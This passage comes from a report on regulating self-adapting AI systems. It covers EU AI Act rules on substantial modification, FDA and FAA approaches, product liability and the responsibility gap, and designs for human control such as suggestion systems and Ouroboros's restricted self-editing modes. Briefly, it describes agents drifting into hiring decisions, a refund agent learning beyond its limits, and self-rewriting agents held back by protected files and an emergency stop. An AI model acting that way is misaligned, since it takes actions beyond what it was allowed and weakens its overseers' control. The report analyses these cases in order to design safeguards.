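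Two of these requirements are particularly important for systems that learn. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. They should be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves abnormally, override its output and stop it. A provider of a self-adaptive system has to find a way to tell them what updates change, although Article 14 doesn't require anyone to approve each update.

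Article 15 requires providers of systems that keep learning after sale to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. For example, a hiring system might learn from the careers of people it recommended. If it wrongly rejects applicants who took time off to raise children, its data will never include their success in the job and will keep confirming the mistake.

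The AI Act requires a new assessment when a system undergoes a *substantial modification*. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amended text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke, defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose.

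Under Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, changes to a learning system don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the time of the initial assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. Recital 128 describes such systems as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out".

The AI Act's approach to planned changes resembles the FDA's, but the reviewer may be different. The FDA examines a manufacturer's plan before approving it, whereas providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves for most of the high-risk uses that the AI Act lists, including hiring. A provider can therefore decide which future changes to plan for without outside approval, although national authorities can investigate later.

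### When the European rules apply

Most of these requirements are not yet in force. The EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). The amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards for meeting them weren't ready.

| High-risk systems | Original date | Date since the 2026 amendment |
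|---|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as hiring and education (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, lists the new dates. By then, the European standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

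Systems on sale before these dates stay outside the obligations until their design changes significantly, according to Modulos, a company that sells compliance software. If a public authority uses such a system, it has to comply by 2 August 2030 even if its design has not changed. The rule seems to favour self-adaptive systems in one respect, because an older hiring tool might change its recommendations considerably by learning from new applications, yet its provider could argue that the design is still the same.

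### Where the European rule is unclear

In a June 2026 paper, the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank, examined the rule on substantial modifications. Companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series that included the paper. These companies have an interest in light rules, although CERRE states that they are not responsible for its conclusions.

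CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) starts with a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. If the retailer also uses it to decide on promotions, feeds it attendance records and adds video analysis, this would probably be a substantial modification. Smaller changes are harder to classify:

| Change to the hiring tool | Who makes it | Why the answer is unclear |
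|---|---|---|
| Using the tool for all the company's jobs | The retailer | The purpose is similar, but the tool now affects more people |
| Regularly retraining it on the last twelve months of applications | The retailer | Accuracy may shift between demographic groups |
| Adjusting the scoring weights and lowering the cut-off in the tool's settings | The retailer | The risks may change although the code and training data have not |
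| Replacing the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one | The vendor | Predictions may become much more or less accurate |

The third change is an ordinary use of a human-adjustable tool, so the rule can apply when a person moves a slider as well as when a system learns. In both cases, much depends on what the provider anticipated. A retailer that makes a change the provider did not anticipate may take on the provider's legal duties.

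CERRE points out that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the initial assessment. A vendor that lets the retailer set five scoring weights to low, medium or high creates $3^5 = 243$ configurations. If the vendor tests them all, the retailer can safely switch between them without a new assessment. The retailer would also have this freedom if the vendor tested only a few and assumed the rest were fine, but there would be much less evidence that switching is safe. A narrower list would be easier to test but would require new assessments more often.

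The wording of the law means a provider can't be sure that a routine technical change is safe to ignore. Recital 128 treats a system as new when a change "may affect" its compliance, and gives a change of operating system as an example. The definition in Article 3 is narrower, because it requires the change to actually affect compliance. Only the article is binding, but courts and authorities use recitals to interpret it.

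Another problem arises when several systems depend on each other. In CERRE's hospital example, one system rates each patient's risk before surgery, and a second system on the ward uses this rating to decide when to raise an alarm. It raises alarms earlier for high-risk patients, and later for low-risk patients so that nurses aren't overwhelmed.

The provider of the first system then recalibrates it on newer data, as planned. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it used to rate 300 of every 1,000 patients as high-risk and now rates only 220 that way. For the other 80, the ward system will now wait for worse readings before it calls a nurse. The new ratings may be more accurate, but nobody tested the ward system with them. The update was probably not a substantial modification of the first system, and the ward system hasn't changed, so the rule may not require anyone to assess the combination.

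The rule fits general-purpose agents worst, because they usually have no initial conformity assessment to compare a change with. An AI office assistant with access to a company's files might start comparing job applicants as part of a larger task, even though nobody deployed it for hiring. CERRE considers the Act poorly suited to a system that acquires a high-risk purpose through its own behaviour, and asks the Commission for guidance. The Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modifications when the paper appeared.

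### Aircraft systems that learn before or during flight

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes a distinction similar to the FDA's. Its July 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* separates "learned" AI, which doesn't change during operation, from "learning" AI, which does.

A company can get approval for learned AI as part of an aircraft's design. The company may collect flight data, retrain the system on the ground and install a new version, but each version must go through safety assurance, the tests and analysis that show its risks are acceptable. The FAA recognizes that this limits how often a company can update a system.

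Even learned AI, which doesn't change after training, is hard to assess. Aircraft engineers normally trace every requirement from the whole aircraft down to the component that fulfils it. They can't do this with a neural network, because no one can explain which of its thousands of weights meets which requirement. The FAA suggests extensive stress testing as a partial solution, and wants to gain experience with low-risk uses first, such as small drones and experimental aircraft.

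The FAA considers it impossible to assess every version of an AI system that learns during operation, so a company would have to show that the learning itself is safe. The agency leaves this to research for now. It warns that a system could learn something inaccurate, or something that holds only in unusual conditions, and become less safe than it was at approval. New rules might therefore require active monitoring or recurrent certification.

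Pilot training is another reason for caution. The FAA stresses that pilots need a solid understanding of how an automated system works and how it can fail. If the system changes between flights, pilots may have been trained on behaviour it no longer has, and they would have little time to discover this in an emergency.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first regulatory proposal on AI in November 2025. The proposal applies to systems that assist people and systems that work with them, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025). It includes supervised and unsupervised learning, but these terms describe how developers train a model and don't imply that the model may keep training in flight. EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, an earlier concept paper, covers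 models that developers freeze before approval and leaves models that learn in operation for later. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

The AI Act's exemption for planned learning, in Article 43(4), doesn't automatically extend to aircraft, so an airline can't rely on it to let an autopilot learn. The Act applies only a few of its articles directly to aircraft and leaves the detailed requirements to aviation law. EASA wrote its proposal in response to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, so the two sets of rules may come to resemble each other.

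### Approving a version, a range or a process

The three approaches differ in what an approval covers. If $A_0$ is the system at the time of approval and $A_t$ is the same system after $t$ updates, an approval can take one of these forms:

- For a *version*, only $A_0$ may be in use.
- For a *range of changes*, any $A_t$ is acceptable as long as it belongs to a set of systems $S$ that the company described in advance.
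- For a *process*, any $A_t$ is acceptable if an approved procedure produced and tested it.

| Product | What the approval or assessment covers | Can the product learn during use? |
|---|---|---|
| US medical device without a plan | A version | Only through changes too small to need a new application |
| US medical device with a plan | A version, a range of changes and the process for making them | Yes, within the plan |
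| High-risk AI system in the EU | A version and a range of planned changes | Yes, if the provider planned for it and the system still meets the requirements |
| Learned AI in a US aircraft | A version, with safety assurance for each new one | No |
| Learning AI in a US aircraft | Probably a process, but no established method exists | Not until research provides a way to assure its safety |

A range works well when its limits are numbers that software can enforce. An insulin pump, for example, can block any dose above a set maximum. Software can't check a new note in an agent's memory this way, because the note may affect any later task.

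Approving a process means regulators don't have to foresee every result, but it relies more on the tests. The FDA combines both approaches by requiring that a change be on the list and that the manufacturer follow the protocol, however well the new version performs. This is sensible because the list still excludes entirely new kinds of change if a test is flawed, and the tests still exclude versions that fail them if the list is badly worded.

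### Are the rules too strict?

Critics can argue that these rules keep worse products in use. A delay in correcting one of the kidney-injury models described earlier could have led to unnecessary treatment if a hospital had relied on it. Companies may also avoid useful improvements if each one could trigger a new assessment. CERRE therefore recommends that routine updates normally stay outside the EU's rule on substantial modifications.

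A plan can handle many unforeseen problems if reliable outcome data is available. In 2009, Google could hardly have predicted how changes to its search engine would later distort its flu estimates, but it could have planned to recalibrate the model every month against official figures. Plans are less helpful when the solution requires a new type of data or a different purpose.

The low number of plans in the US may mean that they are too burdensome. Dabek and colleagues call it a possible "missed opportunity" and suspect that unidentified barriers discourage manufacturers. But their study covers 2023 to 2025, and the FDA didn't issue its final guidance until December 2024. Some manufacturers may also have had no significant changes to plan. A company that wants to add a plan to a device already on sale will probably need a new application, so it may wait until it has another reason to apply.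 The number of plans alone isn't enough to tell which explanation matters most.

A new assessment may also take less work than critics fear. CERRE notes that, under general EU guidance on product rules, a company doesn't have to repeat tests for parts that a modification didn't affect. This exemption helps most with systems built from separate steps, like the home insurer's workflow.

### Are they too loose?

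A planned change can still do harm, as the hospital example suggests. Small changes can also add up to a substantial one, even if none is substantial on its own. CERRE proposes that the EU consider a periodic check on whether a series of updates amounts to a substantial modification, although it warns that this would create more work for providers. The check would be worth the extra work at least for systems that update themselves often, because otherwise nobody may compare the current version with the one that passed the assessment.

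The EU also relies heavily on providers' own judgement. A provider may conclude that its system isn't high-risk, for instance because it only prepares material for a human decision. If the system is high-risk, the provider often assesses its compliance itself and chooses which future changes the assessment covers. Authorities can correct a wrong classification, but only after they find out about it. CERRE emphasizes that this makes it very important to document the original decision.

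General-purpose agents are the largest gap in coverage. Many of the self-adaptive assistants described earlier are neither medical devices nor high-risk systems, so none of the three regimes requires anyone to approve what they learn. This may be reasonable for an assistant that remembers its user's preferred email style, but it is harder to defend when the same assistant can spend money or influence hiring.

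Extending the current rules to agents might not solve this. A provider could write "the agent will learn from customer feedback" in its plan, which would cover even the refund agent in Shao and colleagues' experiment. A useful plan would have to state what the agent must never learn to do, such as issue refunds above a certain amount, and include a control outside the agent's memory that stops the agent from doing it.

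## Who answers for harm after a system has been changed?

In the EU, a company that makes a self-adaptive product will usually have to compensate people it injures, even if nobody foresaw what the product would learn. A business that reconfigures the product can take on the maker's legal duties, but generally only if the changes go beyond what the maker planned. In the US, liability varies by state and often depends on what the maker could have foreseen. Philosophers have argued for two decades about the separate question of whether anyone deserves blame.

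### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) gave the problem its name. Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn during use can cause harm for which it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible. His argument has five premises:

1. People are responsible only for what they control. They have to know the relevant facts and be able to choose differently.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The manual specifies what the machine will do, so the operator answers for using it, and the maker answers if it does something else. If a candle burns a house down in normal use, the owner is responsible, but if it explodes, the maker is.
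3. A machine that learns in use has no fixed behaviour of this kind. What it does depends partly on what it encounters after the sale, which neither the maker nor the operator can predict.
4. People often can't supervise the machine either, because it works too fast or has information they lack.
5. Society won't give up such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work.

Matthias imagines a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money. The maker can point out that the lift had changed its own settings since installation. The building's owner never told the lift to neglect that floor.

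The third premise is the weakest. The maker can predict that some passengers will get stuck, even if it can't predict which ones. If 10,000 lifts each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of stranding someone in a given year, the maker should expect about ten cases. Matthias anticipates this objection and replies that a statistic is no guarantee against errors, so it doesn't settle who is responsible. But people blame a driver who speeds past a school even if the driver couldn't have known which child would step into the road. Matthias also describes errors as an unavoidable part of learning by trial and error, which makes it hard for a maker to claim surprise. The lift's maker could have added a fixed rule that sends a lift to anyone who has waited five minutes, whatever the system has learned.

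The premise is more convincing for open-ended agents, whose future skills are much harder to foresee.

### Three replies

One reply is that whoever chose to release or use a learning system can answer for that choice. Matthias partly accepts this. He says a maker might be responsible for selling lifts without warning buyers of the dangers, but adds that there may have been no safer alternative. That excuse is plausible for a vehicle exploring Mars, but much less so for a shop's refund agent, which the shop could have locked or limited to small payments.

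Another reply is that someone can be liable without being to blame. Matthias mostly discusses moral and legal responsibility together, but the law often separates them. It can make a company pay for an accident even if nobody there did wrong, because the company profits from the product and can insure against the risk. Matthias mentions that societies use taxes and insurance to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. Payment solves the victim's financial problem, but it doesn't provide the explanation people also want from whoever is responsible.

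A third answer is to apply the tracing condition, described earlier, and look for a person who understood the system and knew that others could hold them responsible for it. This works if a company has given someone the job of following the system's changes, but a court can't assign that job after the harm has happened. The job may be disappearing in robotics, where Nguyen and colleagues found that the checking of updates is gradually shifting from human supervisors to models that predict an update's effects.

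The gap therefore seems real but largely avoidable. It arises when a company releases a system that can change in important ways and gives nobody the knowledge or power to stop it.

### The moral crumple zone

Matthias worried that nobody would take the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes a different danger, that the blame will fall on the nearest person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", a human operator with little control over a system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

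Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off backup pumps, and the press blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank and misjudged it. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with a pipe that contributed to the accident.

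In 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. The plane's angle then became so extreme that the computer rejected the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Lowering the nose was the right response, but whenever a pilot did so, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. American news reports focused on the pilots' mistakes.

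US aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, however much of the flight the software controls. Elish argues that control has spread to designers and software while responsibility has stayed with the pilot.

She also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Uber's software misclassified the pedestrian, and the Volvo's own emergency braking was off while that software was driving. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the safety driver, who had been looking down, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

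Elish chose these cases to illustrate an idea, so they don't show how common the pattern is. In a counterexample she gives, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, and the blame fell on its software and manufacturer, not the technicians. The publicity came after months of investigation, and the technicians had no way to see the fault.

None of her main cases involved a system that learned during use. Self-adaptation could make the problem worse, because a supervisor's training goes out of date as the system changes. Approval logs could also mislead investigators. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment failed to reject a dangerous command, and in a real accident the log would show that a human had approved it.

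### Do adjustable tools move the blame to users?

Adjustable settings can shift blame to users, because every setting leaves a record of a user's choice. A vendor that offers a slider from "cautious" to "fast" can point out that the customer chose "fast". Whether that is fair depends on how much control the user had. A manager who tests a new limit on last month's cases has real control, but someone who copies a colleague's settings may not.

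A user who can turn off a dangerous feature is better off than one who can't, even if the setting also gives them some responsibility, so removing settings wouldn't necessarily be fairer. The unfairness comes from treating the existence of a control as proof that the user understood it. EU law now considerably limits this argument in cases of physical injury.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

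The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It covers software and AI systems, including those used over the internet, and treats their providers as manufacturers. It doesn't cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

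A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people can reasonably expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how any ability to keep learning affects the product. In the recitals, the European Parliament and Council add that manufacturers who design products able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. This nearly reverses Matthias's argument, because the unpredictability he saw as an excuse becomes a reason to hold the manufacturer liable.

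Under the 1985 rules, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. The new Directive removes this defence for defects caused by software, updates or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer keeps that control for as long as it can supply updates, so most connected AI products remain within its control.

It also includes modifications by others that the manufacturer authorises or consents to. This matters for human-adjustable tools, because offering an option in the provider's settings menu looks a lot like consenting to its use. A manufacturer doesn't consent to another company's component merely by making a connection technically possible, and courts may have to decide whether offering a setting counts as consent or only as making a change technically possible.

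When a user's mistake contributes to an injury, the effect on compensation depends on who is hurt. Suppose a home robot is defective and its owner increases the danger by choosing a careless setting. If the robot injures the owner, a court may reduce the compensation. If it injures a visitor, the manufacturer owes the visitor the full amount, though national law may let it recover some of the money from the owner. Manufacturers can't use contract terms to exclude liability to injured people, or make an unsafe product safe simply by listing its dangers.

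A manufacturer can still defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available while the product was under its control. This defence could reopen the responsibility gap, because a provider might argue that no existing test could have revealed what its agent would learn. An injured person could answer that the defect was the agent's freedom to learn without limits, which the provider knew about from the start. The injured person's argument fits the recitals better, but courts have not yet ruled on it.

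The Directive also makes it easier to prove a claim involving a complex system. If the claim is plausible, courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and they must presume a defect if the company refuses. If proof is still excessively difficult, for instance because the claimant would have to explain how an AI system works internally, the claimant may only need to show that a defect was likely. The manufacturer may try to rebut any of these presumptions.

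Liability normally ends ten years after a product goes on sale, but a substantial modification starts a new ten-year period, even if the modification results from continuous learning. If a robot went on sale in 2027 and substantially modified itself in 2034, liability would end in 2044 instead of 2037. If the manufacturer had planned for that learning, the change might not count as substantial, in which case liability would still end in 2037.

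The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't purely for professional use, and loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy on their own. The executive in the lift would get nothing under it, and neither would a job applicant whom a hiring tool unfairly rejected. Customers may have to bear such losses themselves. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves the client to bear losses caused by its AI agent.

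The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules, while a leading centre-right member said the AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The debate also concerns harm during testing, before a product is on sale (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*).

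### Which countries have adopted the new rules?

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. It applies only to products that go on sale or into service from that date. The law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) gives the position in late summer:

| Progress | Member states |
|---|---|
| New law adopted | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
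| First steps, but no published draft | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany has since finished, and its new law applies from 9 December (Hesse, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Austria consulted on a draft until 12 November, but its government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). Other countries may also have made progress during the autumn.

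If a country misses the deadline, injured people there generally can't use the Directive directly against a company. They may have to rely on the old national rules, which give the company a defence if the defect arose after the sale.

National laws will also differ in ways that affect AI. Finland doesn't let manufacturers defend themselves by arguing that nobody could have discovered the defect, and Finland and Sweden propose wording that might help claimants benefit from the presumptions, according to Reed Smith. Court rulings will take time because the new rules exclude products already on the market, according to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026).

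### When a deployer becomes the provider

Article 25 of the AI Act covers regulatory duties, not compensation. A deployer takes on the provider's duties for a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The deployer then has to meet the requirements for documentation, testing and human oversight, and carry out a conformity assessment. The original provider is no longer the provider of that system, but normally has to cooperate and supply the information the new provider needs. These duties will apply from December 2027 at the earliest.

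A deployer can become a provider without changing the model. In one of CERRE's examples, a company connects a general-purpose AI system to a tool that reads job applications and returns a ranked shortlist. The new purpose makes the company the provider of a high-risk system. It is less clear whether the company becomes a provider if staff rank applicants themselves but ask a general assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates' skills. CERRE warns that a low threshold for becoming a provider could reclassify many ordinary deployers.

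The Product Liability Directive has a similar rule. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control becomes liable as a manufacturer if they then supply it or put it into service in the course of a commercial activity. They can escape liability by proving that the damage came from a part they did not change. A person who tinkers with a robot at home wouldn't become liable as its manufacturer, because the activity isn't commercial. It is less certain how the rule applies to a business that modifies a system it already uses without supplying it to anyone else.

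### The position in the United States

The US has no equivalent of the Directive. Injured people mostly sue under state law, either for negligence or under stricter rules for defective products. A traditional version of those rules applies only if the product reached the user without substantial change. This requirement can protect a manufacturer whose customer altered the product, but it fits self-adaptive tools poorly because the manufacturer designed them to change.

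California law rejects the simplest version of the responsibility-gap argument. Since January 2026, Assembly Bill 316 has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm or that someone else shares the fault, so Matthias's third premise may return as an argument about foreseeability.

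Courts have also begun to treat AI software as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the mother of a boy who died by suicide sued the company behind the chatbot app he had been using. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims about the app's design to proceed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

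Juries can divide blame between the person using a system and the company that made it. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found a driver two-thirds responsible and Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash in which the driver, who was using Autopilot, had reached for a dropped phone. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, mostly in punitive damages. A jury could divide fault in the same way between a provider and a customer who changed a setting, although Autopilot was not adapting itself to the driver in this case.

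The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill from September 2025, would create nationwide product liability rules for AI. Like the EU's rules, it would make deployers liable as developers if they substantially modified a system.

### One accident, three causes

Imagine a care home in 2029 with a new AI system that watches residents at night. The system estimates each resident's risk of falling on a scale from 0 to 100, and alerts a nurse when someone with a score above 60 starts to get up. One night, a resident with a score of 70 gets up, but no alert sounds because the threshold has moved from 60 to 80. She falls and breaks her hip. Suppose the system is a high-risk medical device and the country has adopted the new liability rules.

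If the system raised the threshold itself after nurses dismissed many alerts, the provider is probably liable. The provider designed the system to learn from dismissals, and it can't use the defence that the defect appeared after the sale if it could still send updates. The care home may also have been negligent if the nurses dismissed alerts without looking, but that wouldn't reduce what the provider owes the resident. Her lawyers would need the history of the threshold, the dismissed alerts and a copy of the earlier version. Running that night's data through the earlier version would show whether it would have sounded an alert.

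If the manager raised the threshold in the settings menu, liability depends on what the provider had tested and allowed. If the menu offered 80 as a normal option, the provider may be liable for offering an unsafe setting, and the home may be liable for choosing it carelessly. If the provider had approved only values up to 70 and the manager bypassed the limit, the home is the more likely defendant. The home may also have made a substantial modification, which would give it the provider's duties under Article 25.

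The log would show the manager's name, the time, and the old and new values. On its own, this could make her the moral crumple zone, blamed for a failure she had limited control over. If the system had been producing 40 alerts a night, 38 of them false, an investigator would also need the record of those alerts, the instructions and any on-screen warning to judge whether she had chosen carelessly or tried to cope with a badly designed product.

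If the provider raised the threshold in an overnight update, it is again likely to be liable, and the home has a good defence if nobody told it about the change. The important records are the version number, the installation time, the test results and any notice to the home. If the provider lowers the threshold again a week later, that doesn't by itself prove the earlier version was defective.

| What raised the threshold | Who is likely to be liable in the EU | Main question in a US court | Most useful records |
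|---|---|---|---|
| The system learned from dismissed alerts | The provider | Could the provider have foreseen and prevented this? | Threshold history, dismissed alerts, a copy of the earlier version |
| The manager changed a setting | The provider, the care home or both | How should the jury divide the fault? | Login, old and new values, tested range, warnings, false alerts |
| The provider sent an update | The provider | Was the new version defective, or the testing careless? | Version number, installation time, test results, notices |

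In all three cases, liability also requires that the missing alert caused the injury. If the resident fell ten seconds after she began to get up and a nurse needed two minutes to reach her, an alert might have made no difference. An EU court can presume causation once the resident has proved a defect that typically leads to such falls, but the provider could use the timings to rebut the presumption.

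These records may no longer exist when the resident sues. The AI Act requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, unless other laws require longer. Under the Product Liability Directive, she has three years to start a claim after she learns of the damage, the defect and who is liable. A care home that deletes its logs after six months could lose the best evidence that the system, not the home's manager, changed the threshold.

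## Which designs combine self-adaptation with human control?

A system can suggest changes for a person to accept, adapt within limits a person has set, adapt freely while keeping a record that lets people reverse its changes, or submit each change to a separate review. Many products use more than one. Suggestions have the best experimental support, though it comes from small studies of office software. Most of the evidence for the other three designs is developers' accounts of their own systems.

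### High automation with high control

The ten-level scale of automation described earlier implies that people lose control as computers do more. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) rejected that trade-off and replaced the scale with two axes, one for how much the computer does and one for how much control people have.

A phone camera combines a high level of automation with a high level of human control. It sets the focus and exposure, shows a preview, and lets the user tap a different point to focus on. A piano offers high control with little automation, an airbag offers high automation with little control, and a mousetrap offers little of either. Shneiderman also warns against too much automation, citing the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, which the manual didn't mention and pilots had not learned to override.

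He supports his claim with six kinds of product: pain-relief pumps, thermostats, cars, household appliances, lifts and cameras. Nearly all show autonomy of action. A dishwasher, for example, runs its cycle without further human input, but it does not adapt how it washes over time.

Only two of the examples touch on autonomy of change. Shneiderman mentions in one sentence that newer thermostats use machine learning to fit residents' schedules, but doesn't discuss who controls what they learn. He also proposes a pump that uses machine learning to choose a dose when a patient asks for pain relief, but doesn't say whether it would keep learning in use.

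His examples therefore show that high automation and high control are compatible when the tool's behavior stays the same. A camera is easy to control partly because a tap always does the same thing. If the response to a tap kept changing, the user would have less control, even with the same buttons.

Separating action from change also shows that people can have almost no control over an action but full control over how it changes, an option that the two axes don't show. For example, an airbag has to inflate before anyone could approve it, but engineers can spend months reviewing a change to its trigger.

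*Balancing Automation With Designerly Autonomy* (Süner-Pla-Cerdà, 2026) found that industrial designers wanted AI tools that learn their habits but also let them control the results precisely. The study drew on 105 questionnaires and 18 interviews.

### Who performs each step?

| Design | Propose | Test | Approve | Put into effect | Undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions | System | The person, if anyone | The person, for each change | System or person | The person |
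| Limits | System | Software checks only the limit | A person, once, for the whole permitted range | System | A person, by resetting the system |
| Log and rollback | System | Nobody beforehand | Nobody | System | A person, using the log |
| Separate review | System | A person, a test program or another model | The reviewer | System or person | A person, using saved versions |

A system that only suggests changes is mixed-initiative, because a person approves each one. A system with a separate review step can be mixed-initiative too, if the reviewer is human. If another AI model reviews the changes, the system as a whole is still self-adaptive.

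### The system suggests and the person decides

Oppermann (1994), in *Adaptively supported adaptability*, evaluated a spreadsheet program that helped people add menu entries and keyboard shortcuts and change default settings. For example, if someone kept using a function with the same values, the program suggested a shortcut. Oppermann found that people accepted adaptations when they could control the timing and content, but that leaving all the adaptation to users demanded too much of them.

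People may accept suggestions in principle but be unable to use them. *What Role Can Adaptive Support Play in an Adaptable System?* (Bunt, Conati and McGrenere, 2004) notes that users of a spreadsheet program often had difficulty with the information in its suggestions.

The same three researchers later measured what good suggestions are worth. Bunt, Conati and McGrenere (2007), in *Supporting Interface Customization using a Mixed-Initiative Approach*, built MICA, which suggests features for the personal version of Microsoft Word that McGrenere and colleagues had tested in 2002. Adding a feature there makes it quicker to reach but also makes the menus more crowded. MICA recommends feature $f$ only if

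$$T_{\text{full}}(f) - T_{\text{personal}}(f) > \sum_{g \neq f}\big[T_{\text{with } f}(g) - T_{\text{without } f}(g)\big].$$

The left side is the time a user would save by selecting $f$ in the personal version instead of the full one. The right side is the time the extra clutter would add to selecting all the other features $g$. Suppose a feature saves two seconds per use but slows 100 other selections by 0.05 seconds each, or five seconds in total. MICA would recommend it to someone who will use it ten times, but not to someone who will use it only twice.

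Twelve people each did two scripted Word tasks, one with suggestions and one without, and repeated each task three times. The times below come from the eight who customized in both conditions. The percentages for each condition include everyone who customized in it.

| | With suggestions | Without suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 28 min 6 s | 30 min 19 s |
| Time spent customizing | 1 min 6 s | 1 min 35 s |
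| Share of MICA's recommended features that people added | 96% | 78% |
| Share of people's additions that MICA did not recommend | 11% | 35% |

(People in the last column never saw the recommendations. Bunt and colleagues worked out afterwards what MICA would have suggested.)

The suggestions cut customizing time by about 30%, which was statistically significant, and total time by about 7%, which was just short of significant. Seven of the eight participants preferred the version with suggestions, and the other was an expert who already knew which features to add.

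The researchers gave MICA a list of the features each task required and participants' own ratings of how well they knew each feature. A real product would have to infer all this from behaviour, so its suggestions would be less accurate.

The experiment also raises doubts about how carefully people decide. Participants followed nearly all of MICA's recommendations, but nobody opened the explanations for them. This did no harm here because the recommendations were good. None of the 12 participants removed any features from their personal version, although it started with some they didn't need, so people may rarely use an undo button even when it is easy to find. In a follow-up, *Understanding the Utility of Rationale in a Mixed-Initiative System for GUI Customization*, many users wanted the explanations, which increased their trust and made the system more predictable to them, but others didn't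 need them.

MICA waits until the user starts customizing before it makes suggestions, which avoids interrupting people but may miss those who need help most. Three of the 12 users made no changes with MICA, perhaps because they never opened the customization mode. Bunt and colleagues proposed that a later version could make unprompted suggestions when the expected saving outweighs the interruption.

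That threshold should depend on the user's skill. In the 2004 paper, Bunt and colleagues simulated people repeating the same Word task. Customizing usually saved more time than it took within 20 repetitions, and often did so immediately for less experienced users, because crowded menus slow them down more. The simulation assumed that people choose exactly the right features, so it supports interrupting a beginner only when the suggestion is likely to be correct.

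### The system adapts within limits

When people set limits, they approve a range of changes once instead of approving each change. This can work in a pain-relief pump, which, according to Shneiderman, typically blocks another dose for six to ten minutes and caps the total over one to four hours. A learning algorithm could adjust the dose within those limits, and the cap would still hold if the algorithm learned something wrong.

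Oppermann and colleagues list five ways to give users control over adaptation: letting them switch it on and off, set its parameters, accept or reject proposed changes, receive notice beforehand, and have sole control over the records of their own behaviour. Users who can delete those records can limit what the system learns from, even if they don't understand how it learns.

Ouroboros applies limits to a much more flexible system. Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues (2026), in *Ouroboros*, describe it as a coding agent that can rewrite its own program, prompts and tools. Its owner chooses one of three modes:

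- *Light* stops the agent from editing its own files.
- *Advanced* allows ordinary edits but protects the files that govern the agent.
- *Pro* also allows edits to protected files, if they pass a review.

The agent can't raise its spending limit with its ordinary tools. A separate program handles the owner's emergency stop command before the agent receives it.

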